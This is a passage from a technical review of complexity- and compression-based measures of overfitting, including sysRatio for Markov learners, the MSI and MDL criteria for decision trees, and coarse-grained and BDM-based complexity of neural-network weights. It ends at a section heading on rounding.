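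Comparing each rule with a shuffled copy of itself avoids the defect of the sysRatio, because the original and the copy have the same length and the same overhead. For the undertrained learner, the rule takes roughly 220 bits under the best possible code and the shuffled copy takes about 250. The ratio is about 0.9, close to what a random rule would give. For the learner with 10,000 training bits, the shuffled copy takes about 1,000 bits and the ratio is about 0.6.

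Ratsaby averages the sysRatio at each order over all training lengths from 100 to 10,000, so the value for order 10 combines rules that compress to short files because they are mostly zeros with rules that are nearly correct. The sysRatio is more useful when the order is fixed and only the training length or the random seed varies, because all files then have the same uncompressed length and the sysRatio ranks learners exactly as the absolute compressed length does.

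Small differences in complexity can also disappear because compressed file sizes are whole numbers of bytes. Ratsaby's *Prediction by Compression* compressed the history of a Markov source once with a 0 appended and once with a 1, then used the two lengths to predict the next bit. Most of the time the lengths were the same, so the prediction was a random guess. To fix this, Ratsaby wrote the history as a list of transitions between contexts, repeating each transition 20 times and the candidate transition 2,000 times.

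With this redundancy, a PPM compressor came close to the best possible error of 0.3 on an order-4 source when its contexts had the right length. LZMA, a Lempel-Ziv compressor, stayed above 0.4 on the same task, however large its dictionary. Ratsaby could not explain why. The gap is consistent with earlier comparisons of context models and Lempel-Ziv methods on Markov sources.

### Later tests

Ratsaby ends the analysis by asking whether one could tune a learner's order without estimating the test error, by watching its mistakes and moving towards a lower sysRatio. Ratsaby says it is not yet clear whether this would be more accurate than ordinary model selection or take less computation. The calculations above suggest it would be no better, at least with the sysRatio, because that ratio keeps falling or levels off while the learner overfits.

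The journal version, Ratsaby's (2011) *An empirical study of the complexity and randomness of prediction error sequences*, again reports that good learners have a low ratio and bad learners a high one. A preprint under the same title has the same set-up and figures as the 2009 paper, including the averages of 129 and 109 and the correlation of 0.925. Neither compares the method with held-out data or cross-validation, which estimates test error by repeatedly setting aside part of the training data. The journal article has five citations in the Scopus database, and there seems to be no independent test of the sysRatio on another kind of learner.

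The closest later experiments, by Valle Pérez and colleagues and by Mingard and colleagues, measured the output strings of neural networks. They avoid the sysRatio's main defect because all the strings they compare have the same length.

The Markov learners' rules could also be written out at a common length. A rule of order 3 can be written for all 1,024 contexts of ten bits by repeating its eight entries 128 times. Every learner's file would then have 1,024 entries, so the sysRatio and the absolute length would rank the rules in the same order of simplicity.

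## Stopping a decision tree with compressed size

Ratsaby fixed the order of each Markov learner before training it. A decision tree grows one question at a time, so compressed size could also determine when to stop growing it. García Leiva, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2019) proposed such a rule in *A Novel Hyperparameter-Free Approach to Decision Tree Construction That Avoids Overfitting*. It uses no held-out data and has no settings to tune.

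A decision tree for classification sorts rows of data by yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as "is X1 at most 50?". Each end point, or leaf, predicts the most common class among the training rows that reach it. If splitting continues until every leaf holds a single class, the tree has usually fitted noise, so most tree builders either stop early, for example at a minimum number of rows per leaf, or grow a large tree and prune it back. Cost-complexity pruning, a common method, minimizes the error plus λ times the number of leaves. The user has to choose λ, usually by cross-validation.

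### Surfeit and inaccuracy

García Leiva and colleagues replace error and leaf count with two ratios of file sizes, which need no λ because they have the same scale:

- Inaccuracy, I, is the compressed size of the misclassified training rows divided by the compressed size of all training rows.
- Surfeit, S, is 1 − C(M)/|M|, where M is the tree written as program text and |M| is the length of that text before compression.
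- The cost is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/I + 1/S).

The text of a tree with one split looks like this:

```
def tree{X1}:
    if X1 <= 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

In a larger tree, further if-else blocks take the place of the return lines. The algorithm, called Minimum Surfeit and Inaccuracy (MSI), works as follows:

1. Start with a single leaf and calculate its cost.
2. For each leaf, find the split that leaves the classes on its two sides least mixed, as measured by their average entropy. Add the split temporarily and calculate the cost of the whole tree.
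3. Keep the split that gives the lowest cost, if that is lower than the current cost, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

### One growth step

Suppose there are 1,000 training rows that compress to 20 bytes each, or 20,000 bytes in total. The current tree has six splits and misclassifies 150 rows. Its text takes 375 bytes and compresses to 144. Each further split adds 60 bytes of text, or 14 after compression. These sizes are made up but realistic for short thresholds. The tree has three leaves that could be split:

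| | Rows misclassified | Inaccuracy | Surfeit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tree | 150 | 0.150 | 0.616 | 0.241 |
| Split leaf A | 100 | 0.100 | 0.637 | 0.173 |
| Split leaf B | 145 | 0.145 | 0.637 | 0.236 |
| Split leaf C | 150 | 0.150 | 0.637 | 0.243 |

The algorithm splits leaf A. If only leaf C had been available, it would have stopped, because splitting C lengthens the text without correcting any mistakes.

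Suppose the best split in the next round corrects a single row. Inaccuracy falls to 0.099 and surfeit rises to 0.653. The cost therefore falls from 0.1729 to 0.1719, and the algorithm accepts the split, even though a split that corrects one row in a thousand has very likely fitted noise.

This happens because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Once inaccuracy is well below surfeit, changes in surfeit hardly affect the cost. A fully grown tree that has memorized the training data makes no mistakes on it, so its inaccuracy and cost are both almost zero, however redundant its text is.

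### Results

García Leiva and colleagues nevertheless obtained small trees. In a first test, they placed 100 random points on a plane, coloured them blue or red according to whether X1 was below 50, and added a red point to the blue area to simulate a measurement error. CART, a standard tree builder, added splits around the stray point, while MSI did not.

The second test used points drawn from two overlapping round clusters, with the overlap increased in small steps and 100 runs at each step. CART's minimum leaf size was tuned for the best accuracy and set to 26 rows.

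| | MSI | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Average number of nodes | 5.7 | 23 |
| Standard deviation of the number of nodes | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Average depth | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Nodes include both splits and leaves. The smaller trees are easier to read and vary less from sample to sample, but the larger trees did equally well on new data. The test shows that CART's extra nodes were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they caused overfitting.

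The third test compared MSI with CART and three other tree builders, C4.5, CHAID and PUBLIC. It used 12 public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, including spam emails, wine ratings and satellite images. García Leiva and colleagues trained on a random 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, usually 100 times. MSI was more accurate than CART on three datasets. On the other nine it was, on average, less than 2% below the best of the other methods. Its trees usually had between half and about a hundredth as many nodes as the other methods' trees. The exception was a set of handwritten digits, where its tree was slightly larger.

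García Leiva and colleagues describe pruning CART for only one dataset, the NASA space shuttle data. Cost-complexity pruning with cross-validation gave a tree of 59 nodes, about twice the 28 nodes of the MSI tree, at the same accuracy. They say that MSI greatly reduces training time, but they report no timings, and the algorithm has to compress the tree's text and the misclassified rows once for every leaf it considers in every round.

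To show that the choice of compressor is not a hidden setting, García Leiva and colleagues repeated the two-cluster test with zlib, bz2 (Python's name for bzip2) and LZMA. Accuracy was nearly the same with all three, and they used bz2 for the real datasets. They also tried six ways of combining inaccuracy and surfeit, which again made very little difference to accuracy. Two of the six are redundant, because the sum ranks trees in the same order as the arithmetic mean, and the product ranks them in the same order as the geometric mean.

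The evidence for this claim is limited, because on that problem even a fourfold difference in tree size did not affect accuracy. The way surfeit and inaccuracy are combined can matter elsewhere. In the example above, the arithmetic mean would reject the split that corrects one row, because the split raises surfeit by 0.016 and lowers inaccuracy by only 0.001.

Splits that correct no training mistakes can explain both the small trees and the similar results. The split with the lowest entropy is often of this kind, because both new leaves still predict the same class as the old one. Such a split lengthens the text and leaves inaccuracy unchanged, so any rule that penalizes surfeit will reject it. This probably happened with the stray red point, since isolating it usually takes several splits and the first of them corrects nothing. If so, growth stopped mainly because no single split reduced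 the training error, and a rule that didn't use compression might have stopped at about the same size.

### What the surfeit term measures

Surfeit is formally defined as 1 − K(X)/|M|, where K(X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the dataset. In practice, García Leiva and colleagues replace K(X) with the compressed size of the tree's own text, so surfeit becomes the text's redundancy. They acknowledge that "an incompressible model for X is not necessarily the shortest possible one".

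The formal definition also has a problem, because K(X) includes the bits needed to print every measurement in every row, while a classification tree takes the measurements as given and predicts only the class. In the example, K(X) would be about 20,000 bytes if the rows have no hidden pattern, and the six-split tree has 375 bytes of text, so its formal surfeit is about −52. García Leiva and colleagues exclude models shorter than K(X), which would rule out every tree with fewer than about 330 splits. A sounder reference would be the shortest program that outputs the classes when given the measurements.

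The practical version can be calculated for trees of different sizes. The table assumes 15 bytes of text for the header and, as before, 60 bytes per split. The compressed file takes 60 bytes plus 14 per split:

| Splits | Text (bytes) | Compressed (bytes) | Surfeit | Increase from one more split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 74 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 195 | 102 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 615 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.008 |
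| 30 | 1,815 | 480 | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 6,015 | 1,460 | 0.76 | 0.0001 |

Surfeit rises as the tree grows because the words "if", "else" and "return" repeat and the compressor's fixed overhead is spread over more text. It rises steeply for the first few splits and hardly at all after thirty. This makes it a poor guard against overfitting, since late splits are the most likely to fit noise.

Very small trees cause a different problem. A surfeit of 0.01 gives a cost below 0.02 whatever the inaccuracy, so a tree with one split would stop growing unless the next split brought inaccuracy down to about 1%. If bz2 produced 80 bytes instead of 74, surfeit would be negative and the harmonic mean would no longer make sense. García Leiva and colleagues do not explain how their program handles this case.

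Surfeit is 1 minus the sysRatio of the tree's text. Ratsaby treats a low ratio as a sign of a good learner, while MSI penalizes it as needless complexity. In both cases the ratio falls as the model grows, largely because of the file format. This happens to help MSI by raising the penalty on larger trees.

Surfeit, the fraction of bytes that compression removes, does not help when comparing two trees of the same size. Suppose two trees each have seven splits, 435 bytes of text and an inaccuracy of 0.10. One reuses a few round thresholds and compresses to 120 bytes. The other has arbitrary thresholds and compresses to 158. Their surfeits are 0.72 and 0.64, so the tree with arbitrary thresholds has the lower cost, 0.173 against 0.176. A two-part code would favour the regular tree by 38 bytes.

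The format also affects surfeit. García Leiva and colleagues argue that a terser format would change the tree's complexity only by an additive constant, which they say can be ignored. That is true of K, but surfeit is calculated by dividing by the length of the text. If a terser format took 20 bytes per split instead of 60 and still compressed to 14 bytes per split, the surfeit of a large tree would approach 0.30 instead of 0.77. Comparing each text with that of a random tree of the same shape would remove most of this effect.

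Inaccuracy has fewer problems. García Leiva and colleagues reason that one mistake repeated many times is easier to correct than many different mistakes, and that it also compresses to a smaller size. But rows of measurements rarely repeat, so the compressed size of the misclassified rows is roughly proportional to their number. In most datasets, inaccuracy is therefore close to the ordinary training error rate.

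### Coding the tree directly

Thirty years earlier, Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calculated a tree's description length without a compressor. They imagine a sender who has the full table of data and a receiver whose copy lacks the column of classes. The best tree is the one that lets the sender transmit the missing column in the fewest bits.

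The sender goes through the tree from the top, writing 1 and the name of an attribute for each split, and 0 and the predicted class for each leaf. For each leaf, the sender then states how many rows are exceptions, meaning their class differs from the prediction, and gives their arrangement, as with the 1s in the earlier string of lopsided tosses. With two classes, at most about half the rows in a leaf can be exceptions, so stating the number takes about one bit less.

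Their example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, described by four weather attributes and labelled suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly. Describing the tree takes 18.2 bits, and stating that no leaf has exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. A single leaf that always predicts "suitable" takes 2 bits, and its five exceptions take 14, for a total of 16. The single leaf has the shorter description, so 14 mornings are too few to justify any split. The perfect tree would have an inaccuracy near zero, and so a very low penalty under MSI.

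The same code applies to the split that corrected one row in the earlier example. With ten numerical attributes and 1,000 rows, describing a split takes about 3.3 bits for the attribute, 10 for the threshold and 3 for the extra structure, or 16.3 in total. If the leaf holds 200 rows, 20 of them exceptions, isolating one exception saves only about 2.3 bits, so the split is rejected. A split would have to isolate at least six exceptions to save more than 16.3 bits. The 16.3 bits stay the same as the tree grows, whereas the rise in surfeit shrinks.

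Using compressed text in a two-part code would not be a good substitute. In the example, each split adds 14 compressed bytes, or 112 bits, about seven times what the direct code needs. Separating all 20 exceptions from the other 180 rows would save only about 87 bits, so even that perfect split would not shorten the total code. Quinlan and Rivest warn that an inefficient code for trees produces trees that are too small. García Leiva and colleagues similarly argue for using surfeit instead of the model's length because MDL tends to favour simple models. But their trees were mostly smaller than those of PUBLIC, which uses description lengths.

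Quinlan and Rivest first grow a tree as far as it will go, even if the total description gets longer, and then remove splits while doing so shortens the description. They do this because some patterns need two splits before either is useful. For example, if a row belongs to class 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, splitting on either condition alone leaves both sides evenly mixed. A method that stops at the first unhelpful split, as MSI does, would never find the pattern.

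Quinlan and Rivest compared their minimum description length (MDL) method with C4, a leading tree builder at the time, on six datasets, training on two-thirds of the rows and testing on the rest. The error rates were similar on three datasets and higher for MDL on the others. On a set of chess endgames, MDL's tree had 15 leaves and an error rate of 17.9%, while C4's trees had 62.6 leaves on average and an error rate of 13.6%. On an artificial dataset with a noisy logical rule, the error rate was 20.5% for MDL and 14.9% for C4. Quinlan and Rivest concluded that MDL's trees for these two problems were probably too small.

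Counting the bits for the exceptions twice made the trees larger and reduced the two error rates to 11.5% and 13.5%. Grünwald and Roos describe the opposite fix for overfitting, which gives less weight to the bits for the data. Quinlan and Rivest had no theory for choosing the multiplier, so it is effectively another λ.

Chris Wallace and Jon Patrick clarified and extended the method in 1993. *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning* (Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal, 1995) then simplified it. The simplified method starts from a fully grown tree and works from the bottom up, comparing the description length when each split is kept with the length when it is replaced by a leaf. Each mistake adds one unit to the description, and each threshold adds a fixed number of units, called its precision. If every split has two branches, describing the extra structure takes about 1.4 units. A split therefore has to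 remove at least three mistakes if the precision is 1, and at least eight if it is 6.

On a letter recognition dataset, raising the precision from 1 to 6 increased the test error from 15.8% to 22.3%, because the algorithm pruned too much. Mehta and colleagues used 1 for all datasets because it gave the best results. A user does not have to tune the setting, but Mehta and colleagues chose it by looking at test errors, partly on the same seven datasets they used to compare the method with others.

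On every dataset in that comparison, MDL pruning had an error rate within one percentage point of the best of the four methods. Its trees were much smaller than those from C4.5 and from C4's pruning method. Cost-complexity pruning gave the smallest trees but took about ten times as long, because it grows several trees for cross-validation.

### Later work

García Leiva has extended surfeit and inaccuracy into a general theory of ignorance, set out in the book *A Mathematical Theory of the Unknown*, and a Python library called *nescience*. The library adds a third term, miscoding, which measures how well the data represent the problem. According to its earlier documentation, the library needed no cross-validation. According to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, version 0.2.0 (August 2025) estimates inaccuracy from errors on unseen data and surfeit from a "normalized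 description-length proxy". Using unseen data gives up much of the original appeal, which was to control overfitting with training data alone.

There seems to be no independent test of the surfeit criterion. The closest large comparison is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), in which van der Linden, Vos and colleagues used 109 real datasets. They studied optimal trees, which an algorithm finds by searching all trees up to a given size instead of adding one split at a time. Of the objectives they tried, including MDL, maximizing training accuracy worked best, provided they tuned the tree's size. With tuning, optimal trees overfitted less than trees grown split by split. Earlier claims to the contrary came from comparisons that tuned the size of only the trees grown split by split.

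Researchers still use direct coding. *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees* (2024) uses MDL to choose trees that predict a whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single class, without a penalty setting to tune. Stopping early can also work without compression. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* (2025) develops a data-driven rule for when to stop growing a tree that predicts numbers. On real and simulated data, the rule matched the accuracy of cost-complexity pruning with much less computation, and the paper proves a bound on the error it adds.

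## Neural network weights: removing noise before compressing

Most digits in a neural network's weight file hardly affect its predictions, whereas the text of a decision tree contains little that the tree does not use. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on randomly chosen batches of examples, so every weight ends in many random digits. gzip and bzip2 have to store these digits exactly, and the digits fill so much of the compressed file that its size barely depends on what the network has learned. To get a meaningful size, researchers first remove the random digits by coarse-graining, which means rounding or simplifying the weights in ways that hardly change the network's loss.

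### Why raw weight files hardly shrink

A weight in the standard 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the remaining digits. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, an ideal code needs one bit for the sign, about 2.5 for the magnitude and nearly all of the last 23, or 26.5 bits in total. If training then made every sign and magnitude perfectly predictable, the ideal size would still be 23 bits per weight, only 13% less, because the last digits would still be random. Real training adds much less structure than that.

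Two experiments confirm this. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) compressed the weights of small transformers with bzip2 throughout training. The compressed size varied so little that it would look like a flat line on the scale of their other plots. It dipped only slightly around step 1,000, when the networks began to predict new data well.

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, used gzip to compress the weights of four fully connected networks with 0.57 to 13.7 million parameters. They trained each network on increasing numbers of Fashion-MNIST images and divided the compressed size of its weights by the compressed size of random weights. Test accuracy improved with more training images, but the gzip ratio had no meaningful relation to accuracy.

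### A picture with flipped pixels

The idea of removing noise before measuring complexity is older than its use on neural networks. In an early example, *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi flipped 377 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 black-and-white picture of a cross. gzip reduced the noisy picture from 4,096 bits to 4,008, and bzip2 to 3,912. Their own compressor, which resembles bzip2 but has no file overhead, needed 3,179 bits.

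They then searched for pictures that were close to the noisy one and also compressed well. The best took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in three pixels. A simple filter that flips a pixel when most of its neighbours have the other colour left 40 errors.

De Rooij and Vitányi chose among the candidates by description length, which is the total number of bits needed for the compressed picture, the number of pixels in which it differs from the noisy one, and the identification of the noisy picture among all pictures at that distance. For about 377 differing pixels, the identification takes about 1,810 bits and the total is about 2,080 bits, some 1,100 fewer than compressing the noisy picture directly. A picture simpler than the clean cross would underfit, because part of the cross would be left in the list of differences, and a more complex one would overfit, because it would include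 some of the flipped pixels.

The search took weeks on a desktop computer for an object with a compressed size of 20,000 bits, or 2.5 KB, and weight files are far larger. The number of changed digits is also a poor measure of the damage to a network, because some weights can change a lot without affecting any prediction, while even small changes to others can affect predictions.

### From weights to a compressed size

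DeMoss and colleagues measure the damage by the change in training loss. No general method can decide which digits of a file are random, but the loss shows which digits the network needs. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Set a tolerance ε, the largest change in training loss to allow.
2. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, if that takes fewer numbers.
3. Round every number to the nearest multiple of a step Δ.
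4. Calculate the loss of the simplified network, and reject it if the loss has changed by ε or more.
5. Compress the simplified weights with bzip2 and record the size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other settings, and keep the smallest size.

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which is a column multiplied by a row. A low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest pieces, where a piece's strength is its singular value, and this gives the closest approximation with that number of pieces. For example, a matrix of 128 × 512 weights has 65,536 entries. Each piece takes 128 + 512 = 640 numbers, so ten pieces take 6,400, and the approximation saves space with up to 102 pieces.

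The setting τ is the share of the total strength to keep. If the singular values are 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a τ of 0.8 keeps two pieces and 0.9 keeps three. DeMoss and colleagues use the same τ for every matrix, but a matrix with a few dominant pieces shrinks much more than one whose pieces are about equally strong.

Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ removes the noisy digits. With Δ = 0.1, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 0.2 and a weight of −0.0312 becomes 0. Weights between −0.5 and 0.5 can then take only 11 values, which need at most 3.5 bits each instead of 32, and fewer if many are 0.

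A network that has lost many pieces tolerates less rounding, so DeMoss and colleagues use Bayesian optimization to search for τ and Δ together. This method uses the file sizes found so far to choose which settings to try next, and it treats rejected settings as if their files were infinitely large.

Their main experiments set ε to 1, which is a loose tolerance. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a network that gave every right answer a probability of 100% could drop to a typical probability of 37%. For comparison, the experiments below have 113 possible answers, so a network that guesses has a loss of about 4.7.

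One can use MDL to choose the tolerance ε by minimizing the compressed size of the network plus the bits needed for the labels. DeMoss and colleagues describe this rule but report results for fixed tolerances. Larger tolerances gave smaller sizes, and the rise and fall described below appeared at every tolerance they tried.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

The experiments use a task that produces grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data quickly and learns the underlying rule much later. The input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is their sum, product, difference or quotient modulo 113 (for the sum, the remainder after division by 113). Of the 12,769 pairs for each operation, one-layer transformers trained on 20% for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers trained on 30% for subtraction and division.

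Networks trained with a penalty on complexity soon reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs but failed on the others. Many steps later, accuracy on the other pairs also rose to 100%. The networks' compressed size after coarse-graining rose while they memorized, peaked, and then fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without a penalty memorized the training pairs but never generalized, and their compressed size rose and stayed high.

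This is strong evidence that compressed size can reflect overfitting, because training accuracy was perfect both before and after the network generalized and could not distinguish the two states. The averages cover six random seeds for each operation. The estimates had to be tight to show the rise and fall in size. The full procedure gave sizes 30 to 40 times smaller than compressing the raw weights. Rounding without low-rank approximation gave sizes about twice as large as the full procedure, and it missed the rise and fall on addition and subtraction in networks whose only penalty was weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

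The compressed size starts out tiny because an untrained network and a network whose weights are all zero both do no better than guessing, with a loss near 4.7. With a tolerance of 1, one could therefore typically round all of an untrained network's weights to zero. Once the network has memorized its training pairs, rounding that far would raise the loss by nearly 5, so many more digits must be kept and the compressed size rises.

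DeMoss and colleagues also introduced a penalty that gave the smallest files. It adds random noise to the weights during training, so the network's performance cannot depend on their low-order digits. It also penalizes the spread of each matrix's singular values, which leaves a few large values and makes the rest small. Rounding exploits the first property and low-rank approximation exploits the second. The small files therefore partly reflect how well the penalty suits the measurement, and comparing them with files from networks trained under another penalty is not entirely fair.

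Even the smallest compressed files are larger than a list of the answers the network learned. Judging by its layer sizes, the one-layer network has roughly 225,000 weights, or 900 KB at 32 bits each, so a file 30 to 40 times smaller would take 20 to 30 KB. At 6.8 bits per answer, the answers to all 2,554 training pairs take 2.2 KB, and the answers to all 12,769 pairs take 11 KB. By Freeborn's definition, the network does not compress its training data, even after it has learned the rule.

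The rule would fit in a program of a few dozen characters, so the excess comes from how a network represents it and from the limits of the compressor. The generalization bound that DeMoss and colleagues calculate from these sizes is too loose to guarantee anything. The sizes are useful for tracking a network during training or comparing it with another of the same design. A single size would not show whether a network had memorized its data.

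In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between data points, and in linear regression, though only with specially chosen starting weights. It disappeared in both when they removed the complexity penalty. They also cite other work in which neural networks grokked without an explicit penalty, so a fall in complexity need not depend on one.

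### A table of small programs

Complexity estimates from coarse-graining and bzip2 still depend on which patterns bzip2 can detect. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues instead build on the block decomposition method (BDM), which uses a table of estimated Kolmogorov complexities for every small block of bits.

To build such a table, researchers run every Turing machine up to a certain size and count how often each block appears as output. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules. If a fraction p of the halting machines print a block, it gets a value of −log2 p bits, so a block that one in a thousand prints gets about 10 bits. The reasoning is that an output that many small machines produce probably has a short program. Leonid Levin proved that, for an idealized version of this frequency, −log2 p equals K up to a constant.

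The largest table for strings covers the machines with five states and two symbols. There are about 27 trillion of these, and running them took 450 days of processor time. Six states would give about 3,600 times as many machines, so the tables cover only strings of up to about a dozen bits and squares of up to 4 × 4 bits.

BDM cuts a larger object into blocks, sums the table values of the distinct blocks, and adds log2 n for each distinct block that occurs n times. If every block has a table value of one bit, the sequence A, A, B, A gets 1 + log2 3 bits for A and 1 bit for B, about 3.6 bits in total, while A, B, C, D gets 4 bits.

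BDM needs an object made of 0s and 1s. One way to turn weights into bits is to keep only their signs, but this throws away nearly all the information. The quantized block decomposition method (QuBD) of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues keeps more:

1. Clip the most extreme 0.1% of the weights in each matrix, and map the remaining range to the whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Write each number with eight binary digits, and collect the digits by position into eight matrices of 0s and 1s, known as bit-planes.
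3. Cut each bit-plane into 4 × 4 squares and calculate its BDM value.
4. Add the values of the eight planes, and divide by the sum for a network with random weights.

For example, with four binary digits instead of eight, the weights 4 and 13 would be 0100 and 1101. The first digits form the plane 01, the second digits 11, the third 00 and the last 01. A final ratio of 1 means the trained weights look as complex as random ones.

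### What QuBD shows about learning

On the four Fashion-MNIST networks, the QuBD ratio fell as the number of training images and the test accuracy rose, reaching about 5% for the largest network. BDM on the signs alone fell by 41% for the smallest network but only 21% for the largest, and it did not track learning the way QuBD did.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also followed the QuBD ratio during training. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, it fell until the network began to overfit, then rose. In a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it fell along with the loss. In a grokking experiment with addition modulo 97, the training error reached zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), but the loss on held-out data reached zero only after about 1,000. The ratio stayed high until then and kept falling afterwards.

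In grokking, QuBD and the measure of DeMoss and colleagues are both higher for the memorizing network than for the generalizing one, but they differ at the start of training. QuBD compares the weights with random ones without using the loss, so an untrained network has the highest possible ratio, while after coarse-graining it has almost the smallest possible file. A high QuBD ratio can therefore mean that the network has memorized its data or that it has learned nothing yet, and one needs the training error to tell which.

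The direct evidence on overfitting in the ordinary sense is limited to one network design on one dataset, repeated three times. The grokking experiment does not suggest that the ratio gives early warning, since the ratio fell only after the held-out loss had reached zero.

The bit-planes also support the claim about chance digits. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues split the weights of five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into 16 planes. Only the top five planes were clearly simpler than those of random weights, and the lowest ones had ratios near 100%. When they rounded the same classifiers' weights, accuracy dropped little until fewer than four to six bits per weight remained. The classifiers could therefore do without most of the digits that looked random.

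### Where the QuBD ratio can mislead

The table of 4 × 4 squares has 65,536 entries, and a large bit-plane soon contains nearly all of them. After that, more weights only raise the counts. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call this saturation and calculate that a random plane contains 90% of all squares once it has about 2.4 million bits. Putting all eight digits of every weight into a single string would cause saturation at about 300,000 weights, which is the main reason for treating the planes separately. The largest Fashion-MNIST network has a layer of 8.4 million weights, well beyond the 2.4 million-bit limit for one plane.

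Doubling the size of a random plane of 8.4 million bits adds 8.4 million bits to its Kolmogorov complexity, K, but adds only log2 2 = 1 bit to its BDM for each distinct square, or 65,536 bits in total. For a large enough plane, BDM is therefore far below K. BDM records how often each square occurs but not where, which isn't enough information to reconstruct the plane.

Gzip distinguished learning much better when Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied it to bit-planes instead of raw weights. They include the result only for completeness, because they see no formal link between gzip sizes and Kolmogorov complexity (K). But a gzip size is an upper bound on K up to a constant, while saturated BDM gives no bound. The gzip result also suggests that much of QuBD's advantage comes from rounding and separating the digits, which can be done before running an ordinary compressor.

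The ratio depends heavily on how much the weights are clipped. The most significant bit of a weight records whether it lies in the upper or lower half of the range. If nearly all weights in a matrix lie between −0.1 and 0.1 but one is 1.0, the middle of the range is 0.45, so every other weight gets a 0 and the top plane looks extremely simple. Clipping removes such outliers, but how much to clip is a choice. Across 100 trained image models, the median ratio for the top plane was 89% with the usual clipping, 78% when clipping only a tenth as many weights, and 35% without clipping. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that the trends in their four networks hold under a different clipping method.

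The choice of random baseline is also a problem, because a freshly initialized network differs from a trained one in the distribution of its weight values as well as their arrangement. If training leaves many weights near zero and a few large ones, the QuBD ratio falls even if the large ones are in random places. Comparing the trained weights with a shuffled copy would show how much of the fall comes from arrangement.

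There is some evidence that the arrangement of weights matters in networks that process images with small filters. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues reordered the weights so that those of one filter were no longer adjacent, the top planes' ratios rose by up to 12.5 percentage points in the classifier ResNet-18. Four other classifiers were less sensitive, and three of them hardly changed.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues list other limits. QuBD adds the planes as if they were independent, so it double-counts any information that two planes share. Their largest test used models of 70 million to one billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. These models had seen their data only once, so the test does not cover overfitting.

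### Networks with one-bit weights

A network whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has no low-order digits to remove. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, used such networks to compare BDM with entropy, the more common measure. They cut each weight matrix into 4 × 4 squares and calculated both measures from the same squares. For most network designs they trained 200 copies on different random halves of the data, and then calculated how closely each measure followed the training loss from epoch to epoch. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations on MNIST:

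| Parameters | Correlation of entropy with loss | Correlation of BDM with loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 872 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.77–0.86 | 52% |
| 1,808 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.90–0.93 | 68% |
| 3,872 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.94 | 80% |
| 8,768 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.93–0.94 | 86% |
| 21,632 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.92–0.93 | 89% |

BDM followed the loss more closely than entropy did at every size, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew. Sakabe and colleagues attribute this to saturation, which makes BDM behave like entropy. The table suggests another cause, since BDM's correlation hardly changes from the second row on while entropy's rises steadily. The largest network's first layer has 12,800 weights, or 800 squares, about 1% of the possible squares.

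Entropy is at a disadvantage when the network is small. The first layer of the 3,872-parameter network contains 200 squares. If all 200 are different, the entropy is log2 200 = 7.6 bits whatever the squares look like, so training cannot change it until some squares repeat. Training can change BDM before then, because BDM is lower for a regular square than for an irregular one. Entropy calculated from smaller blocks might have closed some of the gap with BDM.

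On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation with the loss was 0.30 to 0.46 for BDM and 0.03 to 0.17 for entropy, so neither followed it well. On smartphone sensor data that record whether a person is walking, sitting or lying down, entropy did as well as BDM or slightly better.

As controls, Sakabe and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with shuffled labels and on random images with random labels. There is nothing to learn in either case, so the loss can fall only through memorization. BDM no longer correlated with the loss more strongly than entropy did, which they interpret as a difference between learning and memorizing. But BDM still had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71 with the loss on the shuffled labels, and 0.74 to 0.79 on the random images. It fell as the networks memorized, as it did when they learned, so a falling BDM value does not show that a network is generalizing. BDM's lead over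 entropy is also hard to use as a test without many repeated runs.

The main comparisons also leave out the epochs after the loss on held-out data stopped improving, to avoid overfitting. Sakabe and colleagues also rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, so the correlations do not show how much complexity fell. They say that their conclusions apply only to small networks with one-bit weights.

### How much rounding a model can bear

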